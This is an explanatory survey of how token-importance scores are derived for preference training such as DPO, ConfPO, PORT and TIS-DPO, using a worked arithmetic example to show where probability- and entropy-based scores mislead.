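# Scoring the importance of tokens in language-model outputs: probability-based and heuristic methods and their biases

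## What does it mean for a token to matter to a preference?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the response, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Token-importance scores are meant to show which tokens account for a judgement about the whole response, usually that it is better or worse than another.

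In preference training, a developer collects two responses to a prompt and asks a judge which is better. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a model that outputs a score for a response) or a language model instructed to compare the two. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Because the judge compares whole responses, the data do not show which words decided the choice.

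To see the difficulty, suppose the prompt is "3 rows of 4 eggs, how many?", the chosen response is "Certainly. 3 × 4 = 12, so 12 eggs." and the rejected response is "3 × 4 = 14, so 14 eggs." If we count each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark as one token (real models may split the text differently), the chosen response has twelve tokens and the rejected one has ten.

Most readers would blame the number 14, which occurs twice. The first 14 is a multiplication mistake, and the second copies it, which is consistent with the preceding "3 × 4 = 14, so". A teacher marking the working would circle the first, while someone who only wants to know how many eggs there are would object to the second. The other eight tokens could appear in a correct answer. "Certainly" is as visible a difference between the two responses as the numbers are, but few judges would care about it.

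### From a verdict on two responses to a weight on one token

Most preference training assumes that the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and the probability that the judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

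where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Rewards of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do rewards of 103 and 102.

The older procedure fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the intermediate step. They began from the usual aim, a policy (the model in training) that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference model (a frozen copy of the starting point), with a constant $\beta$ setting the price of drift. The policy that best meets this aim has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that relation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference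 model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$ for short, with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs, is then

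$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, each of the two implicit rewards is a sum as well. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ stands for the prompt and the response tokens before that position. A token weight $w_t$ enters as a multiplier on this quantity:

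$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t} w_t^+\,\ell_t^+ \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} w_t^-\,\ell_t^-\right).$$

Uniform weighting, which sets every $w_t$ to 1, gives standard DPO, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Their own weights form a distribution over the response, multiplied by its length, so the total stays the same and one token's weight can rise only if others fall. If the two 14s took half the total in the ten-token response, each would weigh 2.5 and each of the other eight tokens 0.625. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead keep every weight in the chosen response at 1 and restrict the weights of rejected tokens to the range from 0 to 1, so that no token receives a heavier penalty than in standard DPO.

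A training step on the loss raises the log-probabilities of tokens in the chosen response and lowers those of tokens in the rejected one. All tokens in a pair share one multiplier, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Each token's weight scales its part of the step. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the shared multiplier is $\beta/2$.

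DPO weights all tokens equally, but the resulting changes to the model differ between tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Suppose the policy gives the first 14 a probability of 0.01, since it usually multiplies correctly, and the second 14 a probability of 0.95, since it usually repeats a result it has just written. The sizes are then 1.98 and 0.10, so under uniform weighting the first 14 has a gradient about twenty times as large as the second, at least at the level of the raw scores.

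The token-level form also shows when correct text in a rejected response is safe from being pushed down. If both responses had opened with "3 × 4 =", the four log-ratios would have been identical in both sums and would have cancelled under uniform weighting. Because of "Certainly.", the multiplication follows different text in the two responses, so its probabilities differ and the terms no longer cancel exactly. Unequal weights also prevent cancellation. A shared opening weighted 1 on the chosen side and 0.5 on the rejected side receives a net push upward that does not reflect the judge's preference.

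A model trained with uniform token weights can still score tokens differently. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's per-token log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, can be read as rewards for individual tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and planted two errors in it: an offer of 250k instead of 38k, and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. When they coloured the tokens by log-ratio, the planted errors stood out and the other tokens changed little. This is encouraging for recovering token-level blame from response-level verdicts, but the evidence comes from inspecting examples by eye, with errors the experimenters had chosen, and they called for larger studies.

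### Three things "important" can mean

Papers on token weighting use "important", "critical" and "key" for at least three properties. They come apart even in ten tokens of arithmetic.

The easiest measure to compute is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token, which is high when the model considered the token unlikely. It is calculated from the text and the model alone, without input from a judge.

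Counterfactual importance is how much the judgement would change if someone removed or replaced the token. This is what readers mean when they blame a word. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) state it as their goal in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, where they describe finding tokens with "a decisive impact on human preferences". The direct way to measure counterfactual importance is to edit the text and ask the judge again.

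Another sense is training value, or whether giving the token more weight produces a better final model. The only way to find out is to train a model, and the result also depends on the rest of the data, the learning rate, $\beta$ and the benchmark.

In this example, a judge looks only at the final count of eggs. The probabilities below are assumed, chosen to be plausible for a model that can multiply, and the surprisal uses natural logarithms.

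| Token | Supposed probability | Surprisal | Would replacing it alone change whether the final count is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" in the chosen response | 0.05 | 3.0 | No |
| First "14" in the rejected response | 0.01 | 4.6 | No: "3 × 4 = 12, so 14 eggs" still ends wrong |
| Second "14" in the rejected response | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes: "3 × 4 = 14, so 12 eggs" ends right |

The one token that decides this judge's preference has almost no surprisal, while a polite opening that the judge ignores has sixty times as much. The surprisal of 4.6 for the first "14" correctly measures how unlikely that token was, but it is wrong as a measure of what this judge objected to.

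The last column would change with a different judge or a different edit. A teacher who checks the working would mark down both edited versions, since each still contains a false step, so for that teacher neither 14 is enough on its own. If we instead replace the first 14 with 12 and let the model rewrite the rest, it will very probably continue with "so 12 eggs", which makes the first 14 the decisive token. Counterfactual importance is therefore well defined only once we fix the judge, the replacement, and whether the later text stays the same.

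A token's training value can differ from both other properties. A model that already gives the first 14 a probability of 0.01 has little left to learn from a heavy penalty on it, however obvious a target it looks, and penalizing a mistake the model makes often might help more. Conversely, scaling down the weight of every rejected token by the same factor might improve training simply by making the updates smaller, without identifying which tokens matter. Dutulescu and colleagues make a related distinction. They say most earlier methods estimate how informative a token is, not how penalizing it affects the model. Their own weights take that effect into account, so a rejected token keeps more of its penalty if suppressing it would not work against the chosen response.

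Other work does not separate the three. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects the tokens whose probability falls below the average for the response and calls them "preference-critical". In its example, which resembles the eggs, the task is to sort 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and name the first number. The rejected response sorts them wrongly and answers "1". That final "1" has a low probability, so the method selects it, and here surprisal and blame agree. To support the general claim, the paper observes that low-probability tokens have larger gradients, and that training on them alone produced better models than training on all tokens, whereas training on the high-probability tokens alone produced no gain. Both observations are evidence about training value. Neither involves changing a token and asking the judge again, so the paper is assuming that tokens useful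 to train on are also critical to the preference, and this assumption fails for tokens like the copied 14.

### What the scores are for

The most common reason to weight tokens unequally is to reduce noise. A preference label applies to a whole response, and uniform weighting spreads it over every token, including those that had no bearing on the preference. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) notes that even chosen responses contain low-reward tokens. In the eggs pair, standard DPO rewards "Certainly" along with the right answer. If many chosen responses in the data open that way, the policy may learn the opening as readily as the arithmetic.

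Another reason to weight tokens is to protect the good parts of the rejected response. A wrong answer usually contains correct facts, valid intermediate steps and sensible formatting, and Dutulescu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of the whole answer can suppress these too. The DPO loss does little to prevent this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so rewards of +1 and −1 give the same loss as −1 and −3. Several groups have observed the probability of the chosen response falling during DPO training while the gap widened. Token weights are one proposed remedy, though not every such fall is a sign of damage. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that some decline is expected when the reference model has first been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, because any movement away from that model then lowers their probability on average.

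Scores can also help explain a judgement. Someone auditing a reward model may want to know whether it favours correct answers or confident openings, and someone reviewing human labels may want to know what the labellers noticed. Explanation requires a stricter standard than training, because a weighting scheme can be wrong about many tokens and still improve benchmark results, while an explanation that points to the wrong token is false. Only counterfactual importance meets this standard.

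The methods differ mainly in how they obtain token scores. Some use gradients, as Yang and colleagues and Dutulescu and colleagues do in quite different ways. Huang and colleagues prompt the model to judge the two responses and measure how much attention (the internal weighting by which a model draws on earlier tokens) it gives each of their tokens when producing its verdict. Others apply a fixed rule, such as giving more weight to earlier tokens, or less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. Others still, including Liu and colleagues, compare the probabilities of two models, one more inclined to produce preferred text and the other dispreferred text. Yang and colleagues object that these weights are misleading when the two models disagree for reasons unrelated to the preference. Yoon and colleagues' method requires the least extra computation because it uses only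 probabilities that the policy already computes during training.

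## What can one model's probabilities say about a token's importance?

The cheapest scores come from a single model, usually the policy, and three quantities are in common use. Confidence is the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that occurred. Surprisal is $-\log p$, so the least confident tokens are also the most surprising ones. Entropy belongs to a position in the text and does not depend on which token occurred there:

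$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t),$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It equals the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that position. It is near zero when one continuation is almost certain and large when many are plausible.

Surprisal and entropy usually rise together. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that in a small Qwen model, the median probability of the sampled token falls steadily as entropy increases. But the two measures can differ widely for a single token. Suppose that just before the first 14 in the eggs example, the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98, and gives 14 and one other number 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.11, because nearly all the probability is on 12, while the surprisal of the 14 that follows is 4.6. A score based on surprisal therefore flags the multiplication mistake,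 while one based on entropy misses it. *Which Tokens Matter?* proposes an index that combines the two by measuring a token's surprisal relative to the entropy.

### Probability is already a hidden weight

At the level of a model's raw scores, called logits, a token's gradient has a total size of $2(1-p)$, which is why standard DPO favours surprising tokens even with uniform weights. The size follows from how the model turns logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the log-probability of the token $y$ that occurred is

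$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_y$ is $1-p_y$, and its derivative with respect to any other logit $z_v$ is $-p_v$. The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to $1-p_y$, so the absolute values of the derivatives (their L1 norm) add up to

$$(1-p_y) + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v = 2(1-p_y).$$

At $p = 0.98$ this is 0.04, and at $p = 0.02$ it is 1.96, 49 times as much. A token with 98% of the probability can gain at most 2 percentage points. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a plain sum of token gradients therefore depends mostly on the few tokens to which the model gives low probability, and they divide this factor out when they compute a direction for a whole chosen response.

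The factor of 49 applies to the gradients on the logits. The gradient on the model's parameters also depends on how the parameters affect the logits at that position, so the ratio in a real update will differ. Yoon and colleagues found that low-probability tokens also tend to have larger parameter gradients. Most tokens had small gradients, and a few had very large ones.

The following table applies this to the whole rejected response in the eggs example. The probabilities are again assumed.

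| Token | Supposed probability | Surprisal | Logit gradient, 2(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| = | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 14 (first) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| so | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 14 (second) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| eggs | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The first "14" makes up 32% of the column's total, and the second makes up less than 2%. The comma's gradient is twelve times that of the number that determines how many eggs there are.

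### ConfPO: training on the least confident tokens

ConfPO makes the implicit preference for surprising tokens explicit by keeping only tokens at or below the response's average probability in the loss. The average in the table is 0.69, so ConfPO would keep "3", the first "14", the comma and "so". Those four tokens already supply 86% of the logit gradient under uniform weighting, so the tokens it removes contributed little.

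ConfPO also gives more weight to the tokens it keeps. Yoon and colleagues built it on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. ConfPO averages over the selected tokens only, so in this example the weight of each of the four rises from a tenth to a quarter.

Yoon and colleagues motivate ConfPO with surprisal theory from psycholinguistics, which holds that a less predictable word conveys more information. This information concerns which text was written, not which of two texts a judge prefers, so the case for ConfPO depends on its training results. They trained four models on preference pairs built from the UltraFeedback dataset and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the models' answers to a baseline's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward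 long answers.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO → ConfPO | Raw win rate, SimPO → ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 |

All eight comparisons favour ConfPO, but four of the gains are smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and two more exceed it by half a point or less. The largest gain, seven points of raw win rate on Llama-3-Base, came with answers about 50% longer (an average length of 2,885 against 1,901), and it shrinks to 1.3 points when length is controlled. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, the gains range from 0.2 to 3.1 points. The paper gives the same confidence interval for ConfPO on all four models, 15.1 to 18.0, even where the score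 is 32.8, so the intervals can't be used to judge those gains. Applied to DPO instead of SimPO, the selection raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.2 points on Mistral-Base and 4.0 on Llama-3-Base, although the DPO baselines were published checkpoints, not models trained for the paper.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. ConfPO selects about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49% at the end. When Yoon and colleagues selected the same share at random, the length-controlled win rate fell to 23.3 on Mistral-Base and 24.0 on Llama-3-Base, below SimPO with all tokens. So training on fewer tokens does not help by itself. Low-probability tokens are more useful to train on than random ones, but this evidence also concerns only their value for training.

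### PORT: ranking probabilities within a batch

If the preference labels are unreliable, a large gradient becomes a liability. This is the starting point of Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, who cite estimates that 20 to 40% of the annotations in common preference datasets are wrong. When a label is flipped, training pushes every token in the wrong direction, and the tokens with the largest gradients do the most damage. They derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the update and show that the weights minimizing the bound are proportional to

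$$\exp\big(-\lambda\, \eta\, \lVert \nabla \delta_t \rVert\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is flipped, $\delta_t$ is the chosen token's log-ratio minus the rejected token's at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Where labels are doubtful, this formula shrinks the large-gradient tokens that ConfPO would keep.

Nobody knows $\eta$ for a real pair, and a separate gradient for every token costs too much. PORT substitutes a quantity that needs only probabilities. It pools the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch and gives each token a rank $F$ between 0 and 1, the share of pooled tokens with a lower probability. At each position it then compares the rejected token with the chosen token and sets one weight for both:

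$$w_t = \gamma \exp\big(-\rho\,(F^-_t - F^+_t)\big), \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\ \rho = 0.3.$$

(The caption of the paper's overview figure omits the minus sign, but only the version above fits the theory.) If a rejected token has a much higher rank than its chosen counterpart, this counts as a sign of a bad label and lowers the weight.

This rule follows the theory only loosely. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the gradient quantity it replaces, so a straight-line fit explains about a fifth of the variance. The eggs pair shows one way the rule can go wrong. PORT pairs tokens by position, and because the chosen response opens with "Certainly.", the first 14 is paired with the "4" of "3 × 4" and the second 14 with a comma. If the first 14 has a rank of 0.02 and the "4" a rank of 0.80, both get a weight of 1.90. If the second 14 has a rank of 0.75 and the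 comma 0.30, both get 1.31. The first 14, which is the surprising one, gets more weight despite its large gradient. Deleting the polite opening would change all of these weights. A different batch would also change them, since the ranks depend on which other pairs are in the batch. In a test with a small model, the win rate was 39.1% with one pair per batch and 44.3% with sixteen.

The settings also limit how the rule can weight tokens. A difference in ranks lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. Every token therefore counts for more than it does in standard DPO, and the largest possible weight is less than twice the smallest. Much of the effect may come from $\gamma$, which multiplies all tokens alike and so acts like a larger $\beta$. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the two constants on held-out data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 with $\rho$ at 0.3 increased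 their measure, the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses, from 0.09 to 0.31. When $\rho$ varied from 0.1 to 0.5 with $\gamma$ at 1.5, the gap stayed between 0.26 and 0.31. The tuning grid has no run with $\rho = 0$, which would have isolated the contribution of the token ranks.

PORT did well in experiments where Zhu and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped in the AlpacaFarm dataset, a Llama 2 model trained with PORT beat the model it started from in 67.6% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. On Qwen3-4B, SamS was level with PORT (53.8% against 53.6%). On 100 safety prompts, a classifier rated 55% of PORT's answers safe, 53% of SamS's and 42% of DPO's. That rate is a poor measure of answer quality. In the paper's example, someone asks how to push a sister into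 a river, the PORT model rambles at length about Mother's Day, and the classifier counts this as harmless. None of the baselines weights tokens individually, so the results do not show whether PORT finds better tokens than any rival method.

### Forking tokens

Entropy became popular as a token score through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer instead of a judge comparing responses. The model writes a group of responses to each question. The training algorithm estimates each response's advantage (how much better it is than the average) by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, just as a preference label applies to a whole response. If two of eight responses are right, each token gets about +1.7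 in the right ones and about −0.6 in the wrong ones.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and computed the entropy at each position. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The frequent words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which link one step of reasoning to the next or introduce an assumption. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest average entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think the model chooses between lines of reasoning at those positions.

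They tested this view by changing the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model converts them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a word list. It shows that the model benefits from freedom of choice at these positions as a group, but not which individual choices changed an answer.

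Wang and colleagues then trained models with updates only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.71 points higher on the 2024 contest and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 contest than it did when trained on all tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 5.21 and 4.79 points, and an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with either method. Training on only the other 80% of positions markedly lowered performance, and using the top 10% or 50% worked less well than using the top 20%. Training also left the pattern of uncertainty largely unchanged. About 87% of the high-entropy positions in the trained 14-billion-parameter model's answers were also high-entropy for the untrained model.

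Later work supports the observation that training acts mainly at uncertain positions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a model before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 2,048 tokens of mathematics and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much training had changed it. The top 10% of tokens by entropy took 70.3% of the total change. Much of this follows from the gradient formula. When a response comes from the policy itself, the average size of the logit gradient at a position is

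$$\sum_v p_v \cdot 2(1-p_v) = 2\Big(1-\sum_v p_v^2\Big),$$

which is close to zero wherever one token dominates. A model will change little where its gradients are tiny, whether or not the words there matter.

The expression in brackets is the chance that two independent draws at a position give different tokens. *CreditFilter* (2026) calls this "fork probability" and distinguishes it from "fork consequence", which is roughly how much depends on which token is chosen. The value of a fork is the product of the two. Entropy and the hidden gradient weight track only fork probability, so a position where the model is split between two ways of saying the same thing can score as high as one where it is split between a right and a wrong method.

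Other replies raise further problems with treating entropy as importance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that failed answers keep a higher token entropy than successful ones, across six training objectives and two model sizes, so high entropy can also mean that the model is failing. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens cluster in short stretches of a response. A cutoff at the top 20% may therefore select mostly tokens from one confused passage. The paper's method measures entropy over whole sentences instead, which spreads the selection more evenly.

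*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) partly defends the 20% rule. The entropy at a position limits how much, on average, knowing the final result could change the prediction there. This average change must therefore be small at low-entropy positions, and it can be large but need not be at high-entropy ones. The paper replaces the hard cutoff with weights that vary continuously. However, its bound is an average over tokens the model might produce, whereas a preference pair contains specific tokens that a person or model did produce. The first 14 was a one-in-a-hundred choice at a low-entropy position, so it hardly affects the average even though it is the mistake in this response.

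### Where the scores go wrong, and why

A model's probabilities estimate how often a continuation occurs in a given context, so any unusual token has high surprisal, regardless of its meaning. If an answer calls a patient Thaddeus, and the model gave that name a probability of 0.001, the surprisal is 6.9, well above the 4.6 of the multiplication mistake. An odd bullet symbol or an extra blank line can have the same effect. ConfPO would probably keep such tokens in the loss, and if they occur more often in chosen responses, the policy will learn to produce them along with whatever the judge preferred.

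Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces have the opposite problem. Given the beginning of a long word, the model can often predict the rest with near certainty, so the first piece gets almost the whole score. Yoon and colleagues give the example of the number 22, split into two tokens. ConfPO may select the first 2 and skip the second, although the two digits mean 22 only when they are together. This bias is easy to correct because the surprisals of the pieces add up to the surprisal of the word, so each piece can be given that sum as its score.

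Synonyms are harder to deal with, because they inflate the importance scores of any idea that has many wordings. Suppose that after a comma the model gives "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" a probability of 0.24 each. Whichever word occurs has a surprisal of 1.43, and the entropy is about 1.5, more than twice Wang and colleagues' threshold for a fork. But the meaning they share has a probability of 0.96, and so a surprisal of only 0.04. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the underlying effect in *Surface Form Competition*, which studied multiple-choice questions. There, a right answer such as "computer" can lose probability to an equally good "PC" that is not among the options. Probabilities alone cannot correct the effect, because they do not show which words mean the same thing.

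A decisive word can also be easy to predict. In "Antibiotics do not work against viruses", a competent model might give "not" a probability of 0.97. Its surprisal is then 0.03 and its logit gradient 0.06, although deleting it makes the sentence false. If the rejected response reads "Antibiotics do work against viruses", its "work" is unexpected, so surprisal is high for the error in the rejected response but low for the word that makes the good response correct.

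Low probability reveals only the mistakes that the model would not have made itself. Zhu and colleagues compare a true answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia with a false one that names Sydney. A weak model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 assigns the false answer a surprisal of only 0.1, so the score does not flag the mistake.

The second 14 in the eggs example scores low because the model is copying. Its surprisal is 0.05, and ConfPO drops it. If the remaining 0.05 of probability belongs to a single other token, the entropy is 0.20, too low to count as a fork. A judge who reads only the final count objects to this token, but none of these scores flags it. The same will happen wherever a conclusion follows predictably from an earlier mistake, as it does in most worked solutions.

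### The case for training on uncertain tokens anyway

Despite these biases, uncertainty can still be useful in training. Yoon and colleagues' random control and the poor results of training on the most certain 80% of positions both suggest that these models had the most to learn at uncertain tokens, regardless of what a judge noticed. This is to be expected, because training can change the model's output most where the model is uncertain. If only two tokens are possible at a position, a small step of size $\epsilon$ along the log-probability gradient changes the token's probability by about $2\epsilon\, p(1-p)^2$. This is $0.25\epsilon$ for $p = 0.5$, but only $0.02\epsilon$ for $p = 0.01$ and $0.005\epsilon$ for $p = 0.95$.

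This argument suits entropy better than surprisal, because a very improbable token has a large gradient on its log-probability but little probability to gain or lose. The argument also assumes that the judge or checker supplies the right direction, since uncertainty shows only where a push will have an effect. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) studies a different quantity, attention entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. It warns that analyses that only rank positions, or correlate scores with final answers, may show no more than a correlation, and this warning applies here too.

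For training, the near-zero score of the second 14 may even be correct. The model copies the result it has just written, so teaching it to write "3 × 4 = 12" would also correct the final count, without a separate penalty on the second 14.

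## How do two contrasting models turn probabilities into token weights?

If a second model also gives the name Thaddeus a probability of 0.001, the log-ratio of the two probabilities is zero, so the name gets no weight for being surprising. The log-ratio measures only how the two models' predictions differ. If one model has learned from a judge's preferences and the other has not, that difference may reflect those preferences.

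### The log-ratio as an advantage

The theoretical support for this idea comes from Rafailov and colleagues, in the paper that reads DPO's log-ratios as token rewards. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy earns reward and pays a price $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model, but now each token is a separate decision. Writing token $v$ in context $c$ earns a reward $r(c,v)$, which may be zero until the response ends. Let $V(c)$ be the best total that a policy can expect from context $c$ onwards, after paying for drift, and let $cv$ be the context with $v$ appended. The best policy has the same form as for whole responses, one token at a time:

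$$\pi^*(v \mid c) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,v) + V(cv) - V(c)}{\beta}\right).$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the value of the context:

$$V(c) = \beta \log \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)\, e^{(r(c,v)+V(cv))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives the identity behind most of the methods in this family:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c)} = r(c,v) + V(cv) - V(c).$$

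The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the expected outcome after the token minus the expected outcome before it. $V(c)$ uses a soft average over the tokens the reference model might write, which gives extra weight to those that lead to good outcomes.

The eggs example shows what the identity measures. Suppose the judge gives 1 for a right final count and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After "3 × 4 =", the reference model writes 12 with probability 0.98, and the final count is then always right. Otherwise it writes a wrong product, such as 14, then copies the mistake 95% of the time and recovers the other 5% of the time. The value is 0.99 before the first number, 0.14 after the first 14, and 0 after the second 14, so the advantages are −0.85 for the first 14 and −0.14 for the second.

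This judge evaluates only the final count, but most of the blame falls on the first 14. This is because the advantage matches the version of counterfactual importance in which the later text can change.

For the identity to hold, the judge's verdicts must follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. Both responses must start from the same prompt and run to completion, where the remaining value is zero. Most importantly, $\pi^*$ must be the optimal policy for the judge's reward, but a real DPO model only approximates that policy from a limited number of pairs.

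The last assumption matters most, because any two models satisfy the identity for *some* reward. If we define $r(c,v)$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio, then $V$ is zero everywhere and the policy is optimal for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that a language model is always optimal for some reward, though perhaps not a well-behaved one. A log-ratio is therefore always an advantage under some reward, and only the training data connect that reward to the judge.

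Even unlimited data would not determine the judge's token rewards. If $\Phi$ is any function of the context that is zero at the end of a response, adding $\Phi(cv)-\Phi(c)$ to every token's reward changes the response's total by $-\Phi$ of the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so every preference stays the same. In the eggs example, a judge who deducts a point for the wrong product and returns it if the final count is right gives the same verdicts as a judge who reads only the count, so DPO would learn the same log-ratios from either judge.

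Rafailov and colleagues accept that the data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. Besides the salary example, they show two more altered summaries, which they also judged by eye. The log-ratios marked the false detail in both, a "busted knee" in a summary about a runner and an "iPhone" in one about buying a camera.

### TIS-DPO: an ideal dataset that nobody has

To turn the log-ratio into a token weight, Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward, $R^*$, in every context. This constant is higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones. They argue that no token in such a dataset would matter more than another, and uniform weighting would be correct.

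To get from the real data $D$ to the ideal data $D^*$, they look for the distribution that has expected reward $R^*$ and otherwise stays as close to $D$ as possible. The solution is

$$D^*(v \mid c) = \frac{D(v \mid c)}{w(c,v)}, \qquad w(c,v) = k\,e^{\mu\, r(c,v)},$$

where $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\mu$ controls how strongly reward matters. With a positive $\mu$, tokens with high reward are rarer in the ideal data than in the real data.

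Nobody can sample from $D^*$, so the next step uses importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution with samples from another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, which here is $1/w$. The reinforcement-learning objective therefore multiplies each token's advantage by $1/w$.

Liu and colleagues then solve for the best policy and rearrange the result to express the reward, as in DPO. Dividing the reward by $w$ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty for drift by $w$, so the rearranged formula has $w$ in front of the log-ratio. This produces the token-weighted loss, plus a correction for the policy's overall drift in each response. Removing the correction lowered the share of safe answers in their main experiment only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.3%.

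A token that importance sampling discounts therefore gets a *larger* weight in the loss. This reversal is valid only if $w$ is the same for every token that could occur at a position. The appendix assumes this, although the ideal dataset required $w$ to depend on the token's reward. The proof that the method gives an unbiased estimate also applies only to the objective with $1/w$, not to the final loss. The derivation is best read as a motivation for exponential weights, whose usefulness must then be tested in experiments.

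### Does variation in token rewards make labels noisy?

The case for the ideal dataset rests on a theorem about noisy pairs, in which the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. If both responses have $n$ tokens, all rewards lie in intervals of width $a$, and the expected averages differ by $\Delta$ in favour of the chosen response, the theorem reduces to

$$P(\text{noisy pair}) \le e^{-n\Delta^2/a^2}.$$

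For 100 tokens and a difference of 0.2, the bound is 0.018 when the interval has width 1 and 0.37 when it has width 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that greater fluctuation in token rewards makes noise more likely.

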